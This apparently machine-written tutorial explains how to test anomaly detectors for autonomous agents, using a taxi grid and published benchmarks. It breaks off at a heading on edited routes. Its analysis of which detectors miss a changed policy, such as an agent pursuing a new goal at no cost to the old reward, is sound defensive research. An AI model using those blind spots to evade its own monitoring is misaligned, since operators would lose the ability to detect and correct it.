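# Testing anomaly detectors for autonomous agents: changed policies and random disturbances

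## Agents, trajectories and anomaly detectors

Anomaly detection means searching for records that differ substantially from normal ones. People use it to find fraud, medical problems and production errors, mostly in static data such as images, sound recordings and text. An autonomous agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, a warehouse robot, a driver, or a language model that operates a computer. Each run of an agent produces a different kind of record, a sequence of situations and choices in which each choice helps determine the next situation.

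Operators of such an agent want an alarm when its behaviour becomes abnormal. This can happen in two ways. The agent may competently follow a different policy or pursue a different goal, or the agent may be unchanged while something random interferes with it, such as a slipping wheel or a noisy sensor. A detector can be good at catching one kind of anomaly and poor at catching the other, and its users will only find out by testing it on both.

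### A taxi on a grid

In Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a standard toy environment for programs that learn, a taxi carries a passenger across a five-by-five grid. The *state* is the situation at one moment, made up of the taxi's position (25 squares), the passenger's location (four stands, or in the cab) and the destination (four places), which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. There are six possible *actions*: drive one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or set the passenger down. The *policy* is the rule by which the driver chooses an action in each state. It is usually probabilistic, so in a given state the driver might go east with probability 0.9 and north with probability 0.1. The policy is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

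The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. In this environment it is −1 for an ordinary step, +20 for a correct drop-off, and −10 for an attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. A twelve-step job whose last step is the drop-off therefore earns a total of 20 − 11 = 9, and six extra steps reduce that to 3. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. With these rewards, it learns to take the short route.

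The driver's *intention* is the goal or reward that the policy serves. If the driver gets a point for every square travelled with the passenger aboard, the long way becomes the right one, even though the streets and destination are the same. Different intentions can also lead to the same behaviour. A driver who wants a quick fare and a driver who wants to finish the shift near the station may take identical routes there, in which case we can't tell their intentions apart from a record of the route.

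The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which the environment moves to each next state, given the current state and action. In dry weather, the toy taxi goes where the driver steers. In Gymnasium's optional rain, it goes the intended way with probability 80% and slips to either side with probability 10% each. About one move in five then goes off course even when nothing is wrong with the driver or the car, so what counts as normal depends on both the policy and the dynamics.

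A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states (or observations) and actions in one run, (s₁, a₁), …, (s_T, a_T) for a run of T steps. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024), a study of detectors for decision sequences, converted the GPS points of taxis in Chengdu, recorded every two to four seconds, into states and actions on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. With data of this kind, the detector receives only the trajectory, because the driver's reward and the transition probabilities of the traffic are unknown.

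### From normal trips to an alarm

Most detectors for agents learn only from normal trajectories. The usual reason, given by Oh and Iyengar (2019) in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that there are often no examples of the anomaly, so the detector has to model the normal pattern precisely and treat whatever fits the model poorly as suspect.

For the taxi, the simplest such model is a table of frequencies. Suppose that on past trips to the station, drivers at a certain crossing went east 95 times in 100, north four times and south once. The detector can give each new move an *anomaly score* equal to the negative natural logarithm of its frequency, which is 0.05 for east, 3.2 for north and 4.6 for south. A higher score means the move is more abnormal. Other detectors calculate the score differently. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared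 eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. One of them measures how far a state lies from the average of normal states, and another measures how badly a model of normal runs predicts the next state.

A detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a *threshold*, which typically has to be chosen without any anomalies to test it on. For most of their detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on normal data. The 99th percentile, for example, allows a false alarm on about one normal step in 100. If a trip has 50 steps and the scores at different steps are independent, about 39% of normal trips (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would set off at least one alarm.

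Scoring each step gives the earliest warning but uses the least evidence, and in the rain a single southward move means very little. A detector can instead score a *window*, a fixed number of consecutive steps that slides along the trip. Wang and colleagues used windows of 15 and 20 steps on the Chengdu grid to compute their detector's two features. Several southward moves within one window are hard to attribute to the weather, but a short lapse has less effect on the score of a long window.

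A detector can also give the whole trajectory a single score, such as the average or maximum of its step scores. An average can hide a brief deviation in an otherwise normal trip, while a maximum can get a normal trip flagged because of one odd reading. Either score is final only when the trip ends. *Online Anomalous Subtrajectory Detection on Road Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to notice a driver as soon as the route starts to deviate, which requires the detector to identify which part of the trip is abnormal.

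In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) argued that sequential decisions need their own treatment, because an agent's action changes what the agent meets next and a small departure can grow. If each step of a trajectory could be judged separately, older methods would probably be enough. They describe an agent that drives over a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, and its training prepared it for none of this. They found that much of the earlier work on agents had applied an ordinary detector to observations and ignored their order. The paper is a short position piece without experiments, so it doesn't show how much a detector loses by ignoring the order. Wang and colleagues later followed its recommendation to design a detector that needs neither anomalous examples nor a reward signal.

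### The detour and the stray turn

Taxi fares depend on distance and waiting time, and *MSD-Kmeans* (2019), a paper on outlier detection, reports that some drivers take detours on purpose to raise the fare. Such a driver has a different intention, but every turn is deliberate, the car goes where the driver steers, and the position record is accurate. The trajectory looks smooth and purposeful but follows a longer route. A *policy anomaly* is a trajectory of this kind, produced by an agent with a different policy or intention, or made by a tester who edits a normal trajectory to imitate such an agent's.

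An honest driver may take the usual route with a noisy GPS receiver, so that the recorded position jumps a square to one side and back. Another driver may mostly follow the usual policy but turn at random at some crossings. Both produce a *perturbed anomaly*, a normal trajectory with a random disturbance in its actions or recorded states. Noise in the record doesn't affect the real trip, but a random turn puts the taxi on another street, and the driver has to steer back. Noise is independent from step to step, whereas a *fault* is systematic, such as a receiver that places the taxi one street too far north all day or a steering system that no longer turns left. Wang and colleagues trace abnormal behaviour to an anomalous intention or an unexpected transition, and the cause largely determines which detectors have a chance of finding it.

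These names describe causes, but a detector receives only the trajectory. *MSD-Kmeans* notes that congestion also lengthens honest drivers' trips, and a driver avoiding a closed street may produce the same trajectory as one who is cheating. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the trip, but it cannot establish fraud by itself.

### Why testers manufacture anomalies

Testing a detector requires trajectories that are known to be abnormal, and these are hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues labelled taxi trips by hand in two Chinese cities, Chengdu and Xi'an. They drew the routes between 200 pairs of starting point and destination in each city, highlighted the streets that most trips used, and asked five people to mark abnormal routes and the parts responsible. The marked routes covered 3,930 of 558,098 trips (0.7%) in Chengdu and 2,368 of 163,027 (1.5%) in Xi'an. Five other people relabelled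 a tenth of the data, and when compared with their majority vote, the original labels were 98.7% accurate in Chengdu and 94.3% in Xi'an. Even with this care, a label means only that the trip left the majority's route, and nobody established why any driver left it.

For most agents, even this much is unavailable. Müller and colleagues treat normal data as cheap, and abnormal data as scarce, expensive and in most cases impossible to obtain. When the agents are people, privacy makes abnormal data even harder to obtain. *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues, 2026), which looks for unusual behaviour in months of people's movements, points out that a verified label requires both sensitive location records and proof that an incident took place.

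So testers usually make their own anomalies. *CroTad* (2025), which presents a detector for vehicle routes, uses GPS records from 442 taxis in Porto and from buses in Brisbane. Neither dataset labels any trip as abnormal, so the paper tests the detector on simulated detours at the start, middle or end of a trip, random routes, and splices of two different routes. There are exceptions, such as *OpenClawBench* (2026), which takes naturally occurring anomalies from real agent sessions.

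When anomalies are manufactured, the tester knows exactly which steps are abnormal and can make the deviation as large or small as the question requires. However, the result holds for the manufactured cases and may not hold for much else. If every detour in a test doubles the length of the trip, a detector that only counts steps will score perfectly, but it will miss a driver who keeps to the usual distance and raises the fare by choosing the most congested street.

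Müller and colleagues similarly criticize many tests for trained agents for adding random noise to the observations or turning the picture upside down, because such changes are easy to simulate and anticipate. They prefer anomalies that belong to the environment and are too complex to foresee, such as road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs. They accept that such tests will be less general, because a complex anomaly on a motorway has no counterpart in a warehouse.

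A more modest precaution is to hide the rules for inserting anomalies from the people building the detector. Rahman and colleagues did this for their simulated Tokyo data by having an independent team insert the anomalies. This removes the temptation to fit the detector to the rules, but the anomalies are still limited to those that somebody thought of.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 taxi trips, of which 50 are abnormal. At the chosen threshold the counts might come out like this:

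| | Abnormal trips | Normal trips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 40 | 20 |
| No alarm | 10 | 930 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 60, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a detector that raises an alarm on every trip, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%, gets an F1 of only 0.10. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 95% of the trips correctly.

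All these figures change with the threshold, but *AUROC* does not depend on one. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, and 0.5 is chance. The 50 abnormal and 950 normal trips form 47,500 pairs of one abnormal and one normal trip. At an AUROC of 0.9, the abnormal trip would have the higher score in 42,750 of them (counting any tie as half). Either measure can make a weak detector look strong in some conditions.

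The *base rate* is the share of cases that are truly anomalous, 5% in the example. Precision depends heavily on it because false alarms come from normal trips. Manufactured tests tend to have a high base rate. Wang and colleagues report an anomaly rate of 14.3% for their Chengdu experiments, about twenty times the rate that hand labelling found among taxi trips in the same city. The base rate also depends on whether one counts trips, routes or some other unit. Many trips share a route, and of the 1,688 distinct Chengdu routes that Zhang and colleagues had people inspect, 1,436 (85%) were abnormal, but these made up only 0.7% of the trips. In one of Rahman and colleagues' simulated populations, 0.47% of the people behave abnormally at some point, but only 0.024% of the five-minute slots contain anything abnormal.

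## Where an anomaly enters a trajectory and which detectors can see it

Whether a detector can catch an anomaly depends on where the anomaly enters the trajectory. A trajectory alternates between the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and its probability is a product of factors from both. Most anomalies change only some of these factors, and most detectors measure only some of them.

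### The probability of a trajectory

Let a run start in state s₁ with probability μ(s₁). The agent takes action a₁ with probability π(a₁|s₁), the environment moves to s₂ with probability P(s₂|s₁, a₁), and the two alternate until the run ends. If the agent's choice depends only on the current state, and the environment's move only on the current state and action, the probability of the trajectory τ is a product (∏ₜ means multiplication over all steps t):

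p(τ) = μ(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The factors π are the *policy terms* and the factors P are the *transition terms*. At the crossing described earlier, drivers went east 95 times in 100 and south once, and in the rain a taxi slips to either side with probability 10% each. A driver who steers south and goes south contributes 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to the product, while one who steers east and slips south contributes 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The taxi ends up on the same square in both cases, but the low factor is the policy term (0.01) in the first and the transition term (0.1) in the second. A detector can tell the two cases apart as long as the record includes the action.

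A driver with a different goal replaces π with another policy π′ but leaves P unchanged, because cheating doesn't change how the car responds to the wheel. Worn steering replaces P with P′, while the driver still makes the usual choice in each state. GPS noise changes neither π nor P, but it can make the recorded reading oₜ differ from the true state sₜ. The detector has only the readings, so when a reading is wrong, it evaluates both the policy and transition terms at the wrong state. A single position recorded one square off distorts two transitions, the one into that position and the one out of it, and can also make an ordinary turn look strange.

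In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish faults from noise. They reserve the term "semantic" for disturbances that change the transition function, and they treat sensor noise as a separate, better understood problem because it leaves the underlying dynamics unchanged. The distinction is less clear if the agent steers by the faulty sensor, because it then chooses actions that suit the false position, and its actual route changes too.

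The factorisation separates the choice of action in a given state from the outcome of that action. A changed policy can still make the states look abnormal, because how often a taxi passes through each square depends on both the policy and the dynamics. A cheating driver and a car with bad steering may both turn up in streets where taxis are seldom seen. A detector that uses only states may therefore catch either anomaly, but it can't tell which one occurred.

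Variables missing from the recorded state also matter. If honest drivers avoid a street when it is congested, but the state doesn't include congestion, then the frequencies in π(a|s) are averages over good and bad traffic, and every driver seems to follow a new policy on an unusually busy day.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose that an investigator knows both the normal policy π and the policy π′ of a particular kind of cheat. The natural question is how much more probable the observed trip is under π′ than under π. Both drivers start from the same rank and drive on the same streets, so μ and all the transition terms appear in the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel:

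log [p′(τ) / p(τ)] = Σₜ log [π′(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)]

This is the *log-likelihood ratio* between the policies. The investigator can calculate it without knowing anything about traffic, slippery roads or the car, which helps because the dynamics are usually the hardest part to model. If there is a fault but the driver is unchanged, the policy terms cancel and only the transition terms provide evidence.

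*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) considers a supervisor who gives an agent a reference policy, observes the states and actions, and concludes that the agent has deviated if the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test detects more deviations at the same false-alarm rate, provided that the reference policy and the deviating policy are both fully specified.

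The expected value of the ratio, when the deviating agent produces the trajectory, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It adds up step by step:

D = Σₜ E[ KL( π′(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ) ) ]

E averages over the states that the deviating agent visits. Steps where the two agents would choose the same way add nothing, nor do differences in states that the deviating agent never reaches. For example, an agent that would cheat only on trips to the airport leaves no evidence on a day without airport passengers. If two intentions produce the same action probabilities in every state, D is zero and no detector can tell them apart, however long the record is.

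Requiring both policies to be specified is the practical weakness, because a detector trained only on normal trajectories can estimate π but has no π′ for the numerator.

### Commanded and executed actions

An agent's log may hold the action that the agent *commanded* or the action that the machine *executed*, and when something interferes between the two, this decides which terms look abnormal. Let u be the command and a the executed action, and let random interference turn u into a with probability ν(a|u). A log of executed actions then looks as if it came from an agent with the policy

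π̃(a|s) = Σᵤ π(u|s) ν(a|u)

in an environment with perfectly normal dynamics. A log of commands shows the normal policy in an environment with the dynamics

P̃(s′|s, u) = Σₐ ν(a|u) P(s′|s, a).

So one and the same disturbance looks like a changed policy in one log and like broken machinery in the other.

Many robots record the commanded action rather than the executed one because they have no sensor to check what the motor did. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) deliberately reproduced this arrangement in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which follows up their moon-lander benchmark and tests fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. When an actuator sticks, the log shows the commanded actions, while the executed actions are stored in separate metadata that the detectors don't receive. A detector that looks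 for unusual choices therefore has little evidence of the fault, at least until the fault has carried the agent into unfamiliar states.

Taxi data tend to the other extreme, where the transition terms carry no information. A GPS record contains positions but no steering commands, and the obvious way to obtain actions is to infer them from successive positions. An inferred action of "south" then means only that the taxi was next seen one square to the south. Because the inferred action determines the next state by construction, every slip counts as a decision by the driver.

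### An example with forty steps

Noise and a policy anomaly can leave a similar amount of evidence, yet one can be much easier to detect than the other. For example, suppose a run has 40 steps with two possible actions at each. The normal agent takes the unusual action with probability 5%, independently at every step, and the log records executed actions.

In the noisy version, each action has a 40% chance of being replaced by the toss of a fair coin. The unusual action then occurs with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. The expected log-likelihood ratio per step is

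0.23 × ln(0.23/0.05) + 0.77 × ln(0.77/0.95) = 0.351 − 0.162 = 0.189,

or about 7.6 *nats* over 40 steps (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

The policy anomaly takes the unusual action with certainty at three chosen steps and behaves normally at the other 37. Each of the three steps adds ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats of evidence and the rest add none, for a total of 9.0 nats. An investigator who knew what to look for would, on average, get slightly more evidence from the policy anomaly than from the noise.

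A detector trained on normal runs has no examples of anomalies to learn from, so a sensible test is to count unusual actions. A normal run averages 40 × 0.05 = 2 of them, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 1.38. The noisy run averages 9.2, which is 5.2 standard deviations above normal. A run with the policy anomaly averages 3 + 37 × 0.05 = 4.85, which is only 2.1 standard deviations above normal. The table gives the share of runs in which each of two tests would raise an alarm.

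| Test | Normal runs | Noisy runs | Policy anomalies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm at six or more unusual actions | 1.4% | 92% | 28% |
| Alarm if all three chosen steps are unusual | 0.0125% | 1.2% | 100% |

The second test is perfect on the policy anomaly and nearly useless on noise. It depends entirely on knowing which three steps matter. There are 9,880 ways to pick three steps out of 40, and if all of them are equally likely, the likelihood ratio averaged over them is

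8,000 × C(k, 3) / 9,880,

where k is the number of unusual actions in the run and C(k, 3) is the number of ways to pick three of them. This grows with k and depends on nothing else. Counting is then the best available test, and the 9.0 nats are out of reach. (The logarithm of 9,880 is 9.2, so not knowing the steps costs about as much evidence as the anomaly contains.)

Real policy anomalies are rarely so arbitrary. A driver who wants a longer route has to leave the short one at particular crossings, in an order that works. A detector that represents goals or routes may therefore recover some of the lost evidence, which is the main argument for modeling more than one step at a time.

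The contrast also depends on the sizes chosen. If noise replaced only 10% of the actions, the expected count would be 3.8, which is 1.3 standard deviations above normal, and the counting test would miss most noisy runs as well.

If the log had recorded commands, we could have learned nothing about the noise from the count. Half of the coin tosses agree with the command, so the executed action would differ from the logged one at 20% of the steps, or about eight times in the run. If each action always leads to its own distinct next state, those steps would show outcomes that are impossible under normal dynamics, and a model of the dynamics could detect the noise from any one of them.

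### Detectors that score states

The simplest detectors ignore the agent's choices and ask whether a state resembles those in normal runs. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state s lies from the mean μ̂ of normal states, taking account of how the measurements vary together through their covariance matrix Σ̂:

M(s) = (s − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (s − μ̂)

Suppose a moon lander's tilt and sideways speed each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, with a correlation of 0.9, so a lander tilting right normally drifts right. A reading of two units to the right on both has a distance of 4.2. A reading of two units of tilt to the right and two of drift to the left has a distance of 80, although neither value is more unusual on its own than before.

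One mean and one covariance matrix describe a single cloud of points. If the normal states form two clouds, the mean may lie in the empty space between them, and the most abnormal state would get the lowest score. *Kernel density estimation* avoids this by placing a small bump K of width h on each of the n normal states xᵢ and adding the bumps up. In d dimensions,

p̂(s) = (1 / n hᵈ) Σᵢ K((s − xᵢ)/h), with the score −log p̂(s).

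However, the density estimate's bumps cover a high-dimensional space very thinly. Mittag and colleagues found that the estimate outperformed the Mahalanobis distance in their two environments with six and eight state dimensions, but did worse in all four with 17 or more. In the simulated humanoid, which has 45 dimensions, the AUROC was 0.67 for the density estimate and 0.96 for the Mahalanobis distance.

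An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input x with an encoder f and reconstructs it with a decoder g. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct abnormal inputs badly, so the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². A powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct anomalies well and therefore miss them. An autoencoder belongs in this group if x is a state, but if x is a window of states and actions, it could in principle respond to choices and outcomes as well.

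Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Mahalanobis distance inside the agent's own policy network. They took the activity f(s) of the network's second-to-last layer, sorted the normal states by the action that the agent had chosen in them, and fitted a mean μ̂_c and a covariance matrix Σ̂_c for each action c. The score of a new state is its distance from the nearest group:

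M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ̂_c)ᵀ Σ̂_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ̂_c)

If each group follows a normal distribution, a state's distance from its own group follows a chi-square distribution, so the threshold can come from a statistical table without tuning on anomalies. Taking the nearest group can only lower the distance, so the true false-alarm rate should, if anything, be below the nominal one. They also tested a robust version that estimates means and covariances from the most tightly packed part of the data, in case the supposedly normal runs already contain outliers.

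Although actions define the groups, the score is a minimum over all actions and doesn't depend on which one the agent took. An agent that does the wrong thing in a familiar state therefore gets the same score as one that does the right thing. The anomalies in the tests on Atari games were accordingly all anomalies of the state, namely random noise, images altered to mislead the policy, and images from other games.

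Any detector that scores one state at a time should catch a noisy sensor whose readings leave the normal range, but it should catch a changed policy or a fault only if the agent ends up in unusual states. A taxi that takes a detour through busy streets may never reach such a state.

### Detectors that predict the next state

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. The detector raises an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong, so it checks the transition terms. Later comparisons tend to use the version proposed by Haider and colleagues, the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM).

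To build it, they let a trained agent run under normal conditions, record its transitions, and use one part of them to fit the model and another part to set the threshold. The model consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean μ_θ and a variance σ²_θ for every coordinate of the next state, and training minimises

log σ²_θ(sₜ, aₜ)/2 + (sₜ₊₁ − μ_θ(sₜ, aₜ))² / 2σ²_θ(sₜ, aₜ).

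The variance lets a network admit that some outcomes are random by nature, as in the rain. Differences between the five networks reflect a lack of data. At each step in use, the detector draws 200 possible next states from every network, 1,000 in all, and compares each ŝ with the state that actually follows:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)², where i runs over the n coordinates of the state.

The detector then combines the 1,000 errors into one score. Haider and colleagues found that the way the errors are combined affects the detector's sensitivity, and that choosing a method is not straightforward. In their moon-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues used the smallest error, so a step counts as abnormal only if none of the predicted outcomes comes close to what happened. When Haider and colleagues applied an unexpected force to a simulated robot arm after 50 steps, the errors of most samples rose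 at once.

The procedure uses the same policy to collect the training data and to run the tests. That makes sense for detecting changes in the environment, but the experiments therefore don't show how the detector responds when the policy changes. The factorisation suggests it should barely respond, because the score depends on the outcome of an action and not on whether a normal agent would have taken it. If a taxi driver turns south for dishonest reasons, the car still goes south, as the model predicts.

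As an exception, a policy anomaly can set off an alarm where the model has too little data to predict well. The model has learned only from the places the normal agent visited and the actions it took there. If the 100 recorded trips through the crossing were the only data, the model would have been trained on a single southward turn. A neural network may predict badly from so few examples, even though the physics is the same as everywhere else. Collecting more data or training a better model would remove the alarm. In the 40-step example, the normal agent takes the unusual action in one step out of 20, so a model with a reasonable amount of data would have learned its consequences, and a detector using that model would miss all three chosen steps.

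Mittag and colleagues tried to close this gap with an *occupancy* detector, which measures the Mahalanobis distance of state and action together. It reacts to unfamiliar combinations of state and action, even where each transition is easy to predict. On its own it ranked tenth among the fifteen detectors, and adding it to their best detector brought no improvement. However, the main comparison used only sensor noise, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. It didn't include agents with a different policy, for which the occupancy score ought to be most useful, so the result is weak evidence about policy anomalies.

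*Ensemble disagreement* also uses several dynamics models, but it compares their predictions with one another and ignores the state that actually follows. With M models whose predictions ŝₘ have the mean s̄, the score is

(1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖².

The dynamics models in an ensemble should agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree where they had little. If gravity on a simulated moon suddenly doubles, five well-trained models will make similar but wrong predictions of a lander's next position. Their prediction error will be large, but their disagreement will stay small until the lander falls into states missing from the training data. A lander that flies competently to a distant part of the map may cause strong disagreement even though it obeys the normal laws of motion. Among the detectors based on dynamics models, disagreement should therefore be the more promising one for policy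 anomalies, provided that the agent enters unfamiliar states.

The later study by Mittag and colleagues tests detectors on two faults that allow a check on these arguments. In one, the simulator exaggerated every movement of *Acrobot*, a two-jointed pendulum. In the other, the moon lander's log showed each state a few steps late. The table gives the AUROC from comparing each abnormal score with the score of an undisturbed run at the same time step.

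| Detector | Acrobot with exaggerated movements | Lander with delayed states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Kernel density | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder on states | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| One-step prediction error | 0.87 | 0.69 |

A delayed state is a normal state that arrives at the wrong time, so the detectors that score states do no better than chance. Prediction error has some advantage, because a late state no longer fits the action logged beside it. For the pendulum, the gap between 0.59 and 0.87 is what one would expect if disagreement ignores the outcome. In the earlier benchmark, however, state density was the best detector of a stuck actuator, presumably because the fault soon drove the lander into unusual positions.

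### What changes when the model ignores the action

Some predictive detectors don't use the agent's actions. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to forecast a process from its own past, and monitored the forecast errors. They described the task as detecting changed dynamics. Haider and colleagues objected that the abnormal cases in that work came only from noise added to the observations, which doesn't count as a change in dynamics under Haider and colleagues' definition.

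A model without actions learns a mixture of the two kinds of term:

p(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

It should therefore react to a changed policy as well as to a fault. At the taxi's crossing in dry weather, such a model gives the square to the south a probability of 0.01, which is how often the driver turns south there, and the surprise is 4.6 nats. A model that is also given the action would register no surprise. In the rain, most arrivals on that square come from cars that slipped while heading east. The square's probability rises to 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.103 and the surprise falls to 2.3 nats, so a deliberate turn can be mistaken for a slip.

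Mittag and colleagues compared versions of one detector with and without the action. Including the action increased the average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.958 and triggered the alarm about six steps earlier. They suggest the gain was small because their agents were almost deterministic, with only a little random exploration, so the action could mostly be predicted from the state. They expect a larger gain for agents whose choices vary more, but have not tested this. These results are for noise and faults. For policy anomalies, the version without the action could well do better, because including the action removes the factor that has changed.

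### Detectors that score choices

The most direct way to examine the policy terms is to estimate the normal policy from past trajectories and score each action by its *surprise*:

z = −log π̂(a|s)

The frequency table for the taxi did this for one crossing, and a neural network trained to imitate normal agents can do it when there are too many states to tabulate. The score uses only the normal policy, whereas the log-likelihood ratio also uses the unknown alternative. In the 40-step example, each unusual action raises the summed surprise by the same amount, so the score is equivalent to the counting test and also performs well on noise but poorly on the policy anomaly.

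High surprise can also occur where normal agents split between actions. If half of all drivers turn left at a crossing and half turn right, either choice scores 0.7 nats, so a trip through many such crossings has a high total even if every decision is normal. Subtracting each state's average surprise corrects this. Wang and colleagues use a related idea as one of their detector's two features, which rates how good an action is for the normal task.

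The opposite error, never taking the unusual action, is harder to notice. An agent with this policy scores 2.1 nats over 40 steps, while the normal agent averages 7.9, so a detector that raises an alarm only at high scores will rate the changed policy as exceptionally normal. Even a detector that also checks for low scores could not reliably identify the change from one run of this length, because 13% of normal runs contain no unusual action either.

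Action surprise should miss faults when the log records the agent's commands, because the agent still makes its usual choice in each state. Sensor noise that is only in the log raises action surprise, because the agent's actions fit the true states but look unusual for the recorded ones. If the agent acted on the noisy readings, its actions fit the recorded states and the surprise stays low.

### Detectors that infer a goal

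*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Oh and Iyengar proposed it for anomaly detection, to their knowledge for the first time, on the grounds that the most serious anomalies are often intentional. They start from the *maximum-entropy* model, in which an agent prefers trajectories with a high total reward but doesn't always achieve the best:

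p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, with R(τ) = Σₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r_θ is a neural network that assigns a reward to each step, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Under the toy taxi's rewards, the direct trip earned 9 points and the trip with six extra steps earned 3. The model would therefore make the direct trip e⁶ (about 400) times as probable as that particular detour.

Training raises the rewards along the recorded trajectories and lowers them along those that an agent pursuing the current reward would produce. It stops once both sets earn their rewards in the same places. Calculating Z exactly would require the unknown dynamics, so Oh and Iyengar estimate it from trajectories sampled from a policy that they improve during training. After training, a new trajectory with a low learned reward is a possible anomaly.

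One detector uses an ensemble of reward networks trained on resampled data instead of a single network. If the networks give a trajectory conflicting scores, the detector can pass it to a person instead of raising an overconfident alarm. This Bayesian approach can also tolerate a few anomalies among the training trajectories, which is useful because a company's past trips probably include some dishonest ones.

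A learned reward might recover some of the evidence that a count of unusual actions discards. If the detector has learned that normal drivers want to reach the station quickly, it can judge a rare street by whether it leads there instead of treating every departure from habit alike. This depends on inferring the right goal, which behaviour never fully determines. For example, a reward of zero for everything meets the method's basic requirement that no other policy earn more than the observed one. The maximum-entropy model narrows the choice by selecting the reward that makes the data most probable, but the learned reward is still a guess in places that no normal driver visited.

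An agent with a new goal also goes undetected if it gives up none of the old reward. For example, a driver who picks the most congested of several equally short streets would go undetected if the recorded state doesn't include traffic. Because the formula has no transition terms, ending up in a bad street by accident lowers the reward as much as deciding to go there. An operator can tell from a low score that the trip served the usual goal badly, but not whether the driver or the car was responsible.

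In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) list further problems with earlier detectors of this type. Someone has to tune a threshold for each application, sensor noise hurts performance, and the learned reward inherits the assumption that the observed expert behaves optimally. Their own detector, for simulated cars, learns the reward from ranked trips. They add different amounts of noise to a competent driving policy, rank the resulting trips from worst to best, and train the network to give better trips a higher total reward. Later training adds trips that end in hazards. They report an AUROC of 0.90 on more than 14,000 simulated trajectories with anomalies such as zigzagging, tailgating and sudden braking.

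Such a ranking removes the need to assume an optimal expert, but it also changes what the reward means. A network that has learned to rank noisy driving below clean driving has learned, at least in part, to measure noise. The ranking does not cover a car that drives smoothly and safely to the wrong address. The method may therefore be better at detecting clumsy or dangerous driving than competent driving toward a different goal, even though it infers a "reward".

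### What each detector should detect

The predictions below assume that the detector was trained only on normal runs and that its model fits those runs well. "Unfamiliar" means that the training data contained few or no similar cases.

| Detector | Changed policy | Random actions, executed actions logged | Random actions, commands logged | Dynamics fault | Noise in recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
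| Mahalanobis distance, density or reconstruction error on states | Only if the agent reaches unusual states | Only if the agent reaches unusual states | Only if the agent reaches unusual states | Only if the agent reaches unusual states | Yes, if readings leave the normal range |
| Prediction error with the action included | No, except in unfamiliar states or after unfamiliar actions | No, with the same exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
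| Ensemble disagreement | If states or actions are unfamiliar | If states or actions are unfamiliar | Late, once states become unfamiliar | Late, once states become unfamiliar | If readings look unfamiliar |
| Action surprise | Yes, but weakly if the unusual choices are few | Yes | No, unless the agent reaches unfamiliar states | No, unless the agent reaches unfamiliar states | Yes if the agent acted on the true states, otherwise no |
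| Learned reward | Yes, if the new goal costs some of the old reward | If the random actions are costly | If the resulting states are costly | If the resulting states are costly | Unreliable, because it rewards states that never occurred |

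## Building test agents that follow a different policy or goal

To test whether a detector can identify a changed policy, a tester needs trajectories that another policy could have produced. Editing recordings of normal runs takes less work than building another agent and recording it. Such an agent can be made by cutting its training short, training it on another reward, or putting it in a normal agent's place on a team, for example. The resulting anomalies differ so much that a detector can do very well on one kind and fail completely on another.

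### Edited routes

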